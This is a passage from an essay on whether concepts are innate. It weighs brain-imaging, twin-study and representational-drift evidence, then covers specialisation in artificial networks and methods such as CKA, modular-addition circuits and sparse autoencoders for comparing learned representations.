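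Matching geometry doesn't guarantee matching content either. A third brain might have the same three distances between its patterns for roses, tulips and spoons. Researchers know what each pattern stands for only because they know what they showed the participant. The philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, argues more generally that similarity can't give a representation content, because similarity comes in degrees and truth does not. One reader replied that similarity can at least make a representation more or less accurate, as with a model aeroplane. But a model is accurate only as a model of a particular plane, and resemblance doesn't determine which plane it represents.

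### Individual maps of meaning

Some differences in geometry are stable features of a person. In a 2014 study, Ian Charest and colleagues scanned people on two days as they looked at pictures of unfamiliar things and of things that mattered to them personally. Each person's geometry was much the same on both days and distinguishable from other people's. For the personally meaningful pictures, it also predicted how the person's similarity judgements would differ from everyone else's, which is good evidence that the differences in geometry were not just noise. At least some of these differences probably come from experience, since people have to learn which things matter to them personally.

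Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, looked for such differences in how people understand stories. They scanned 24 people while they listened to the same stories for about two hours. For each voxel, they estimated how its activity depended on features of the words' meanings, and measured how far each person's estimates were from the rest of the group's. The estimates differed most between people in regions that represent social information.

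The preprint suggests that these differences may reflect cognitive traits unique to each person. Gallant Lab's announcement of the study omits the "may". The evidence doesn't yet support the stronger wording, because the researchers did not link the differences to behaviour. A reviewer in *Open reviews (2025)* suggests checking whether estimates from one half of the stories match those from the other half. Without that check, it is hard to tell how much of the variation would reappear if the same people heard different stories.

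The variation in social regions is compatible with an innate concept of mind, because stories about people also bring to mind what each listener has learned about friends, families and quarrels. Two people could share an innate concept BELIEF and still respond differently to a story about a jealous brother.

Two studies disagree about which concepts vary most between people. *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, a study of 90 words in 20 adults, concludes that individual differences increase as words become more abstract. Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*. Nativists tend to think that abstract concepts such as AGENT and CAUSE are innate, so anyone who used shared activity patterns to test for innateness would get opposite answers from the two studies.

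### Patterns that drift in one animal

Even in one animal, a pattern can change while what it represents stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In a 2013 study, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues spent weeks tracking "place cells" in the mouse hippocampus, which are active when the animal is in a particular location. Any two sessions had only about 15 to 25% of their active cells in common. But the cells that reappeared were active in the same locations as before, and there were enough of them for the researchers to work out where the mouse was.

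In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues found drift in the parietal cortex of mice. The mice ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right depending on what they saw. Over several weeks, individual neurons started responding, stopped, or responded at a different point in the maze, but the mice continued to perform well.

If an animal can keep a representation for a month while many of the cells that carry it change, two animals should be able to share a representation without using matching cells. The evidence is limited, since it concerns places and mazes rather than concepts, and other parts of the brain may be more stable. This drift is compatible with the stable human geometries that Charest found, because a voxel averages over so many neurons that its response could stay the same while individual neurons changed.

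### Why a shared pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient

The case against using shared patterns as a criterion of innateness has two parts. The first is that an innate concept doesn't need one:

1. Whether a concept is innate depends on how people come to have a representation with that content.
2. Different vehicles can carry the same content.
3. So an unlearned process could give two people the same concept with different patterns.

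The second is that a learned concept can have one:

1. People with similar brains can learn similar things from similar experience.
2. What they learn can then produce similar patterns.
3. So two people's patterns for a concept can match even though both of them learned it.

Shinkareva's experiment strongly supports the second argument. Nobody is born with the concept DRILL, but activity patterns from other people's brains helped to identify when a participant was looking at a drill. Some of the voxels that helped identify tools were in areas that control movement, which makes sense if people have learned to use tools with their hands.

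The first argument shows only that unlearned development can produce different details in different people, as it does with fingerprints. Everyone grows ridges on their fingertips, but even identical twins have different prints. Concepts might not develop like fingerprints, though. The maps in sensory cortex are among the best candidates for innate structure in the brain, and their layout varies relatively little between people. Someone could reasonably take this as weak evidence that innate structures tend to be uniform, and so that highly variable patterns are more likely to be learned. Shared activity patterns would then be some evidence that a concept is innate, but an innate concept could still have different patterns in different people.

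### One model brain or several

Viola objects that neuroscientists often ignore this variation. He calls their usual approach the "Platonic Brain Model", because it treats one abstract brain as a model of nearly everyone's. Researchers exclude participants who seem unusual, often left-handers among them, and average the data from the rest. According to Viola, the philosopher Zina Ward has shown that there is no neutral way to do this averaging, because aligning brains by one property, such as microscopic anatomy, can misalign them on other properties.

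Richard Henson defended the approach in 2005 by arguing that if the mapping from functions to brain structures varied dramatically between people, averages over random groups would not give reliable results. Since they do, he concluded, there must be a normal mapping. But averages can be reliable without describing everyone. If 70% of people use spot X for a task and 30% use spot Y, large samples will reliably show activity at both, although nobody uses both.

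Fodor had concluded from the possibility of such variation that the attempt to pair psychological functions with brain structures might be hopeless. Viola looks for a middle course, in which each map holds for a particular population. For example, some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and this activates areas near their primary visual cortex. A map that includes echolocation would hold for them but not for most people. Someone can belong to several populations at once, and can join or leave one by learning something new.

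Viola's proposal does not imply that concepts are learned, because a population could also consist of people with similar genes. Whether a concept is innate depends on why the population's members have similar brains. People who grow up together usually share both genes and experience, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### What twins can separate

Twin studies separate them by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If *g* is the proportion of the variation that comes from genetic differences and *c* the proportion that comes from the environment twins share, their expected correlations on a simple model are

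*identical twins = g + c*

*fraternal twins = g/2 + c*

so that

*g = 2 × (identical − fraternal)*

If the correlations were 0.5 and 0.4, for example, *g* would be 0.2 and *c* would be 0.3. Experiences that only one twin has, together with measurement error, would account for the other half of the variation. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins, which may not be quite true.

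Polk, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Nature versus Nurture in Ventral Visual Cortex*, found that activity patterns for faces and places were more similar in identical twins than in fraternal twins, but patterns for made-up words were not. We would expect this if genes influence the layout of visual cortex more for things our ancestors saw than for writing. However, the study had only 24 pairs of twins.

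Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr (2020), in *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas*, studied 134 identical and 78 fraternal twin pairs. Identical twins again had more similar maps than fraternal twins for faces and places, and also for bodies. Similarity in brain shape did not explain this, because identical twins' brains were just as similar in shape in voxels without a significant genetic effect. In voxels with a significant effect, genes accounted for about 25% of the variation. That figure is probably too high, because selecting significant voxels favours those where chance inflated the estimate.

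*Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* reports a similar result for face areas in 121 identical and 75 fraternal twin pairs. But both studies used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, so the second is not an independent replication.

Genes could make two people's face maps similar without having anything to do with faces. Abbasi and colleagues point out that face areas favour the centre of the visual field and place areas the edges, so the twins might have inherited similar maps of the visual field. Alvarez, Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex*, found that identical twins have more similar maps of the visual field in early visual areas. But the genetic influence was weaker for distance from the centre of gaze than for direction, and this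 explanation depends on distance. Inherited visual field maps may therefore explain only part of the similarity.

Experience that twins don't share also matters. Park, Park and Polk (2012), in *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, scanned 16 pairs of identical twins. In the word area, twins' responses were less similar in strength for words than for invented characters that nobody had learned to read. The researchers attribute this difference to each twin's own experience. That explanation assumes that measurement error was about the same for words and invented characters. The study also compared the overall strength of the response, not its pattern.

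The comparison between layout and geometry is the most relevant to the dispute about innateness. Petre and colleagues (2025) estimated that genes accounted for 4% of the variation in layout and 1% of the variation in geometry, and concluded that geometry is learned. They describe layout as "highly heritable", but 4% is low. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 2 to 6% for layout and −2 to 5% for geometry, so these figures don't clearly show that the two differ in heritability.

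A later analysis of 394 twins, *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2026), again found that geometry was less heritable than layout. It also found that geometry was sensitive to the environment in which the twins developed, whereas the earlier study had found no role for their shared early environment. If this sensitivity to environment holds up, it is better evidence of learning than low heritability is.

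Heritability concerns differences between people, so it is a poor guide to what they have in common. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost them in accidents. The heritability of finger number is therefore low, even though having ten fingers is innate. Similarly, if an innate process gave everyone the same geometry, a twin study could find little genetic variation. Genes could also influence where a concept is represented in the brain even if people learned the concept. Twin studies can show why two people's activity patterns are similar, but not whether the concept they represent is innate.

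### Whether brain evidence could count against innateness

Brain evidence may seem never to count against nativists who don't require matching patterns. They can say that an innate process produced a concept's activity patterns whether those patterns are the same in everyone or differ from person to person.

This objection would succeed against a nativist who said nothing about how or when the concept develops. But it assumes that brain evidence has to be about activity patterns. By Bayes' rule, if a finding would raise the odds of innateness, looking for it and not finding it must lower them at least a little. Nativists who count face-selective neurons in inexperienced chicks as evidence for an innate face detector must therefore accept that not finding them would have been evidence against one.

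If people don't share an activity pattern, nativists need to say what they do share in order to make predictions. One possibility is a geometry, meaning how similar the patterns for different concepts are to one another. We could then test whether infants' patterns for people are already more similar to their patterns for animals than to those for tools. But adults can share the concept DOG without sharing a geometry, since a vet and a person who is afraid of dogs may relate dogs to other things differently. Learning can also produce a shared geometry, as it does in separately trained artificial networks.

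Another possibility is functional role. Dogs cause B's pattern, and the pattern leads B to expect barking, which helps explain why it is about dogs and not tulips. Different brain systems can play the same role, as in cases of degeneracy. But people can also learn a representation with that role, so if they share it, we can infer that they have the same concept but not how they acquired it.

The definitions of innateness concern a shared developmental process. Such a process could produce the same concept with different activity patterns in different people, and the concept would still be innate if the process didn't depend on learning it from experience. A nativist about AGENT might predict that infants' brains distinguish agents from other moving things before the infants have had much chance to learn the difference. Researchers could test this by training a separate classifier on each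 infant's brain activity, so the infants' patterns wouldn't need to match. If sensitive tests repeatedly failed to find the distinction until infants had plenty of relevant experience, that would be evidence against this account.

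## Specialised units in artificial networks that started from random weights

Genes and experience both influence how a child's brain develops, and researchers can rarely change one while holding the other fixed. In an artificial network, they can change the architecture (the units and how they connect), the starting weights or the training data while holding the other two fixed. They can also remove any unit and see what the network can no longer do.

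### What counts as innate in a network

The closest counterpart to innate structure in an artificial network is whatever the network has before training, including its architecture, starting weights and learning rule. If the starting weights are random, nobody has put knowledge into them, so any specialisation that appears during training must come from the architecture, learning rule, data and task.

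The comparison with brains is loose. Most networks learn by calculating how much each weight contributed to an error, and brains may not learn this way. Researchers also choose the task, so a bias towards faces could enter through that choice even if the starting weights are random. It is also unclear what training corresponds to in nature. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, treat it as covering both evolution and learning within a lifetime. On that reading, a trained network can show that a task favours specialisation, but not whether natural selection or a child's own learning produced the specialisation in brains.

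### Faces and objects in the same network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network."

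*Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) reports results for one of these networks, which had learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. The researchers studied its filters, which are groups of units that detect the same feature in different parts of an image. For each task, they identified the 20% of filters in one late layer whose removal most harmed performance. Removing the face filters cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and removing the object filters cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. Large drops are to be expected, because the researchers chose the filters for the harm their removal did. The two tasks depended on largely different filters, which is better evidence of separation.

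Nothing in the architecture or starting weights favoured faces, but the training did, because the network had to tell 1,714 people apart. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) describes a network trained without that requirement, on about 1.2 million unlabelled photographs. It was trained to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Tests with pictures that neuroscientists use to find selective regions in the brain found separate groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words.

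Different groups of these units also helped the network recognise different categories. Prince and colleagues added a simple classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, removed one group of units at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell in each category. The losses from removing different groups were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. So the network developed specialised units for faces and for words by the same general process, although evolution had time to prepare human brains only for faces.

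Miao and Dobs also tested whether a network needs the particular units that have become specialised. They permanently disabled the face filters and retrained the network on both tasks, and it recovered fully. It also recovered when they disabled the face and object filters together. When they disabled filters only at the start of retraining, the object filters largely returned to their earlier specialisation, and the face filters did so more reliably if the network was relearning both tasks. The study did not establish whether the recovered networks had new face-selective units or spread the processing across more units.

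Adam, who lost brain tissue on his first day of life, never learned to recognise faces. But he had damage on both sides of his brain, while these networks kept all their earlier layers and could be retrained for as long as the researchers chose. It would therefore be hasty to infer that his cortex had lost something innate that the networks never needed.

### Why patches form, and why they form in the same place

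The units in an ordinary network have no meaningful position, so they can be specialised without being localised. Neurons take up space, and so do the fibres between them. Blauch and colleagues calculate that a simplified brain of 100 billion neurons, each connected to all the others, would need a radius of more than eight kilometres. Topographic networks imitate this pressure by placing units on a grid and penalising long connections. In Blauch and colleagues' models, training minimises

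*total cost = task error + λ × wiring cost*

*wiring cost = sum over connections of D² × W² / (1 + W²)*

where *D* is a connection's length, *W* is its weight, and *λ* sets how much wiring matters. A connection of weight 1 costs 4 × 1/2 = 2 if it is two units long, and 36 × 1/2 = 18 if it is six units long. It therefore pays to put units that work together close to one another.

*A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) describes an earlier version of the model, which developed clusters for faces, objects and scenes. But the clusters moved when the researchers changed the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. A local wiring cost could explain why people have a face patch, but not why it is in much the same place in everyone.

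The 2025 model adds a second wiring penalty, on connections from an earlier layer that contains a map of the visual field. Blauch and colleagues also chose typical sizes for what the images showed, so scenes tended to fill most of the image, while faces and objects were smaller and in the centre. They trained eight copies with different random seeds and compared them with brain scans of eight people. Face and scene patches now appeared at opposite ends of the grid in every copy, with face patches near the connections from central vision, as in people. When the researchers removed the second penalty, patches still formed, but their layout varied from copy to copy.

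So a face patch can have a consistent location without any innate information about faces. The built-in part is a map of the visual field, much as Arcaro and Livingstone proposed for monkeys. Apparent size can't be the whole explanation, though, because faces and objects had identical size distributions, yet damage near central vision mainly affected faces and damage further along mainly affected objects. Telling faces apart may require finer detail. The researchers also decided in advance what the model would look at. If babies look at faces because of an innate preference, that preference could also contribute to the location of their face patches.

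Similar models now exist for language. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model to predict the next word while also rewarding neighbouring units for responding alike. For each layer, they calculated

*spatial cost = ½ × (1 − r)*

where *r* is the correlation between how similarly two units respond and how close together they are. The cost is 0 if closeness predicts similarity perfectly and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. The trained model had clusters of units that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and other clusters that preferred nouns or verbs. It was slightly worse at predicting words than a copy trained without the spatial cost. Rathi and colleagues conclude that one spatial principle drives the organisation of the human language system. A reward for similar neighbours almost guarantees clusters of some kind, so the more informative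 result is that these clusters resembled those in the brain.

*Topoformer* (2025) describes a model that instead restricts connections to nearby units, and compares the model's layout with brain scans of five people reading sentences. In the language areas of all five, nearby spots responded more alike than distant ones, and the broad patterns in the scans could be lined up with those in the model.

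*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) separates selectivity from location more clearly. Its model handles images, sounds and text. A version without the spatial loss had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered. The spatial loss gathered them into patches, though it had less effect on units for language, reasoning about minds and demanding tasks than on units for vision and hearing. In these models, then, a patch shows that similar units are close together, but not how they became selective.

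### Language-selective units without a spatial cost

Large language models also start from random weights, and they learn mostly by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched these models for language units with the sentence test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that removing the units that AlKhamissi's team found significantly impaired the models' language.

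*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the test may just have picked out outlier neurons, whose removal can do damage whatever their function. It also criticises an earlier search for language units for not checking whether the damage was limited to language.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the effect of removing units that respond to grammatical agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb, with the effect of removing the same number of random units. Removing the top 0.5% of agreement units had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, against 0.97% for random units. With the top 5%, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%. The result at 0.5% is good evidence that the chosen units matter for grammar, but the result at 5% mostly shows that removing that many units damages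 the model whichever ones are chosen.

Multilingual models also have parts that matter more for one language than for others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed the 1% of weights most important to all the languages tested, and the models became much worse at predicting words. Removing weights that mattered mainly to one language did more selective damage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models in Chinese and English. Removing units selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing units selective for English reliably hurt English more in only five. The method of measuring a unit's importance also affected which language could be localised and how cleanly.

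These models started from random weights, so any specialisation for Chinese comes from training. This doesn't show that children lack an innate system for learning language. A language model is trained on far more words than a child could ever hear, and a special-purpose system might allow children to learn from less.

### Selective units before any training

Some selectivity appears without training. In 2021, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reported that some units in networks with random weights responded selectively to faces and could support face detection. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, one group found units that preferred particular numbers of items in a network trained only to recognise objects, and another group later found such units in untrained networks.

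Both groups explained the number units as sums of simpler ones, some of which become more active as the number of items rises and others less active. Here is a made-up example with one unit of each kind, and a third that adds their activity and subtracts a threshold of 6, with negative results counting as 0:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
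| Falling unit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum minus threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The third unit responds most strongly to three dots, although nobody designed it to and it has had no training. With different weights, it would respond most strongly to a different number. A large random network contains so many combinations of weights that, for each small number, some units are likely to respond most strongly to it.

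On the minimal conception of innateness, this selectivity is innate because the network didn't learn it. It is less clear that the units represent anything. Prince and colleagues found that in one late layer of an untrained copy of their network, 14.6% of the units passed the test for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. But the untrained units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures, so these units are poor candidates for representations of the categories. They had probably responded to simple features, such as shading or outline, that happened to distinguish the categories in the first set.

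Even a unit that passed on every set would lack a functional role, because no later unit in a random network uses its activity as a sign that a face is present. Researchers can train a classifier to detect faces from the unit's activity, but the classifier has then learned which units to rely on. The untrained network provides responses that are useful for a concept, but they get their functional role from learning.

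These results also affect how much we can infer from face-selective neurons in inexperienced animals. The earlier illustration gave such a response a 50% chance with a special-purpose face system and a 5% chance without one. If random wiring alone would produce some face-selective cells 30% of the time, finding them multiplies the odds by much less than ten:

*0.50 / 0.30 ≈ 1.7*

The chicks' neurons are then weaker evidence than they seemed, but their behaviour is harder to explain by chance. If random wiring determined what each chick approached, some would prefer faces and others upside-down faces or rows of dots. Inexperienced chicks tend to share a preference for face-like patterns, so something must link their face cells, or some other detector, to approach behaviour in much the same way in each bird.

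### Starting weights from a compressed code

Animals have many innate abilities. Spiders, for example, spin webs without being taught, yet their genomes, like ours, are too small to list every neural connection separately. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) ask how a simple genome could produce a working circuit. Anthony Zador, one of the researchers, uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on how much wiring information can pass from one generation to the next.

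Their solution uses a small "genomic" network to represent the genome and a large network to represent the brain.

1. Each unit in the large network has a label, a little like the chemical markers that help real neurons find their partners.
2. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and calculates the weight of the connection between them.
3. Repeating this for every pair produces all the large network's weights.
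4. The researchers adjust the genomic network until the large networks it generates do well at a task.
5. They can then generate a new large network and test it before it has had any training of its own.

Suppose two layers have 1,000 units each, so there are a million connections between them, and each unit has a ten-digit binary label. A genomic network with 20 inputs, 30 intermediate units and one output has only 20 × 30 + 30 = 630 weights, so the code is nearly 1,600 times smaller than the wiring it generates.

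The large network is competent from the start, and nobody has specified its connections one by one. In the terms of *Rethinking Innateness*, its innate ability is representational, because it lies in the weights, yet it needs far less information than the book predicts for representations. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also models innate behaviour with compact wiring rules, and gives newly hatched turtles heading for the sea as an example of such behaviour. These models show that a small code can specify an ability, but not that any human concept gets into the brain this way. The genomic network gets its information from the repeated adjustment in the fourth step, which stands in for natural selection.

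Some abilities may fit through the genomic bottleneck more easily than others. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared judging whether a count is odd or even with judging whether an item matches an earlier one. When networks learned the tasks directly, the weights for matching were consistently more complex and seemed harder to compress. If this holds more widely, how well an ability's wiring compresses could help show whether the ability could plausibly be innate, whatever part of the brain it uses.

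In the original version of the method, the same code always produces the same weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the code sets a range of likely weights for each connection, and each new network gets random weights from those ranges. Two networks with the same "genome" then differ in their wiring but can share an ability that neither has learned, which is consistent with organism nativism.

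## Finding the same learned concept in separately trained networks

Artificial networks that start from different random weights can also learn the same ability separately. Two networks that both learn to tell dogs from other animals, for example, might sort pictures alike but rely on different features, such as the shape of the ears in one and the presence of a lead in the other. To show that the networks have learned the same concept, researchers need to find what represents it in each one, then show that the two representations respond to the same things and play the same role.

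Researchers can record every unit in both networks, which nobody can do with two brains. The difficulty is knowing what to compare with what.

### Why matching units doesn't work

Suppose a network's output is three times the activity of hidden unit 1 plus five times the activity of hidden unit 2. If we swap the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same for every input. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this is true of any layer in which each unit applies the same function to its own input. Ten such units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. So unit 7 in one network need not do the same job as unit 7 in another, even if the two networks compute the same function.

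If two networks differed only in the order of their units, an algorithm could find the best one-to-one pairing. But information carried by a single unit in one network may be spread across many units in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that we could stretch or rotate a layer's whole pattern of activity and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. The network would work as before, but its units would respond differently.

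### Comparing networks by geometry

Kornblith and colleagues therefore compare how each network relates the examples to one another, as representational similarity analysis does for brains. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), works as follows:

1. Show both networks the same *n* examples and record the activity of one layer in each.
2. Put each network's activity in a table with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Call the tables *X* and *Y*.
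3. Within each network, calculate how similar the activity is for every pair of examples.
4. Calculate how well the two sets of similarities agree.

In the most common version, steps 3 and 4 reduce to one formula:

*CKA = ‖Y<sup>T</sup>X‖² / (‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ × ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖)*

Here *‖ ‖* means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and *T* means swapping its rows and columns. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if we reorder the units, rotate the whole pattern of activity or multiply all of it by the same number.

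If each network has only one unit, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two units. Suppose that, after subtracting the averages, one unit's activity is −1 for a dog, −1 for a cat and 2 for a hammer, while the other's is −1, 0 and 1. Then

*CKA = (1 + 0 + 2)² / (6 × 2) = 0.75*

Both units separate the animals from the hammer, but only the first treats the dog and the cat alike.

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks that had started from different random weights, where earlier measures failed. But a high score can be misleading. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even unrelated networks score above 0, and that the score rises with the number of units. If each network has *d* units that vary independently and equally, their result implies roughly

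*CKA by chance ≈ d / (n + d)*

With 1,000 units, the chance score is about 0.09 for 10,000 examples and about 0.5 for 1,000 examples. Kornblith's team reported that wider networks learn more similar representations, and some of that increase in similarity may come from this bias.

Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

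CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most, so the score might barely change if one network lacked a concept that affects only a few examples. Low scores are also hard to interpret. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA grouped networks by their architecture even when they had all learned the same task. The architectures may have led to different solutions, or CKA may have picked up differences that didn't matter for the task.

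### The clock and the pizza

A single score can't show how a network solves a problem, but for very simple problems, researchers can work out the network's whole calculation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. Their networks used a modulus of 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add.

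The networks learned a position for each number, and in the ones that the researchers analysed most closely, these positions formed circles:

*position of a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p*

The modulus is *p*, and *k* is a whole number that determines the order of the numbers around the circle. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found networks that add the two angles, which Zhong's team calls the clock method. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

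*cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb*

*sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb*

The network then compares the resulting point with the position of each possible answer *c*:

*clock score for c = cos w(a + b − c)*

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. This method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Networks can do this with attention, a mechanism that lets one part of the input control how much another part contributes.

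Networks without working attention used a different method, which Zhong's team calls the pizza. They average the two positions, and the midpoint is

*½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)*

*½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)*

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. The line is at half the angle it needs, so it has to double the angle. It can do so with the approximation

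*|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t*

which is never wrong by more than about 0.17. Ordinary units can easily compute absolute values, so this step doesn't need attention. The result is

*pizza score for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)*

The extra factor means that the score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Here are four sums that equal 8 on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
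|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint for 2 + 8 is also the centre, although the answer is different. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of *k*, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, which take up six dimensions, it got 91.4%. A clock network also reduced to six dimensions got every sum right.

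The researchers also measured how a small change in each number's position affected the output. The two effects should match in the pizza method, which treats the positions symmetrically, but generally not in the clock method. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. So two networks can answer every question correctly and still seem to calculate the answers differently.

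### Are the clock and the pizza the same method?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives conditions under which we can recover a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 0, 4 and 8 leave no remainder when divided by 4, so 8 is the only number that meets both conditions.

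Mathematicians call such sets cosets. A modulus of 59 has no useful cosets because 59 is prime, but McCracken's team thinks that networks use approximate ones. Each circle puts the numbers in a different order, and a neuron that uses a particular circle responds to a run of neighbours on it. If a network adds up the evidence from *m* circles, the score for an answer *c* is

*score for c = cos w<sub>1</sub>(a + b − c) + cos w<sub>2</sub>(a + b − c) + … + cos w<sub>m</sub>(a + b − c)*

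The right answer scores *m*, because every cosine is 1. A wrong answer may score high on one circle but is unlikely to score high on all of them. The researchers prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random circles are enough for a modulus of 59 to give a 90% chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough.

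The number of circles in trained networks did grow roughly like this in clock, pizza and simpler designs. When the researchers replaced the responses of neurons with the sine waves that their theory predicts, the networks usually still got every answer right.

Any two successful methods count as the same if we describe them abstractly enough, which is also a problem for claims about multiple realisation. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard procedure for searching a network of links, which programmers can implement in several ways. Their abstract description still lets us predict how many circles a network will use, but it leaves out the factor that makes the pizza method worse at some sums. We would need that factor to predict which mistakes a damaged network will make.

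A follow-up from the same group makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons that use one circle together, including those in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. The first-layer activity of both networks formed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts. A design that receives the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead:

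*torus: (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)*

*disc: (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)*

Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc, so the researchers treat the disc as a flattened version of the torus. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, doesn't occur naturally. That may be right about the first layer, but the two networks' outputs still responded differently to changes in their inputs. Both networks might start from the same disc, with the clock network correcting for the disc's weakness later.

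It is also unclear how far the circles generalise. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in a circle. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

Researchers know in advance what a network for modular addition should compute, but they have no such guide to the concepts in a large language model. Individual neurons don't help much, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a network's activity that stand for some property of the input. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a few entries in a long list:

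1. Researchers record a language model's activity, *h*, at one layer while it processes text.
2. The encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number gives the strength of one candidate feature.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

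*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many features)*

where *λ* determines how heavy the penalty is. Some versions instead set a limit, such as 64 active features out of 16,384. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

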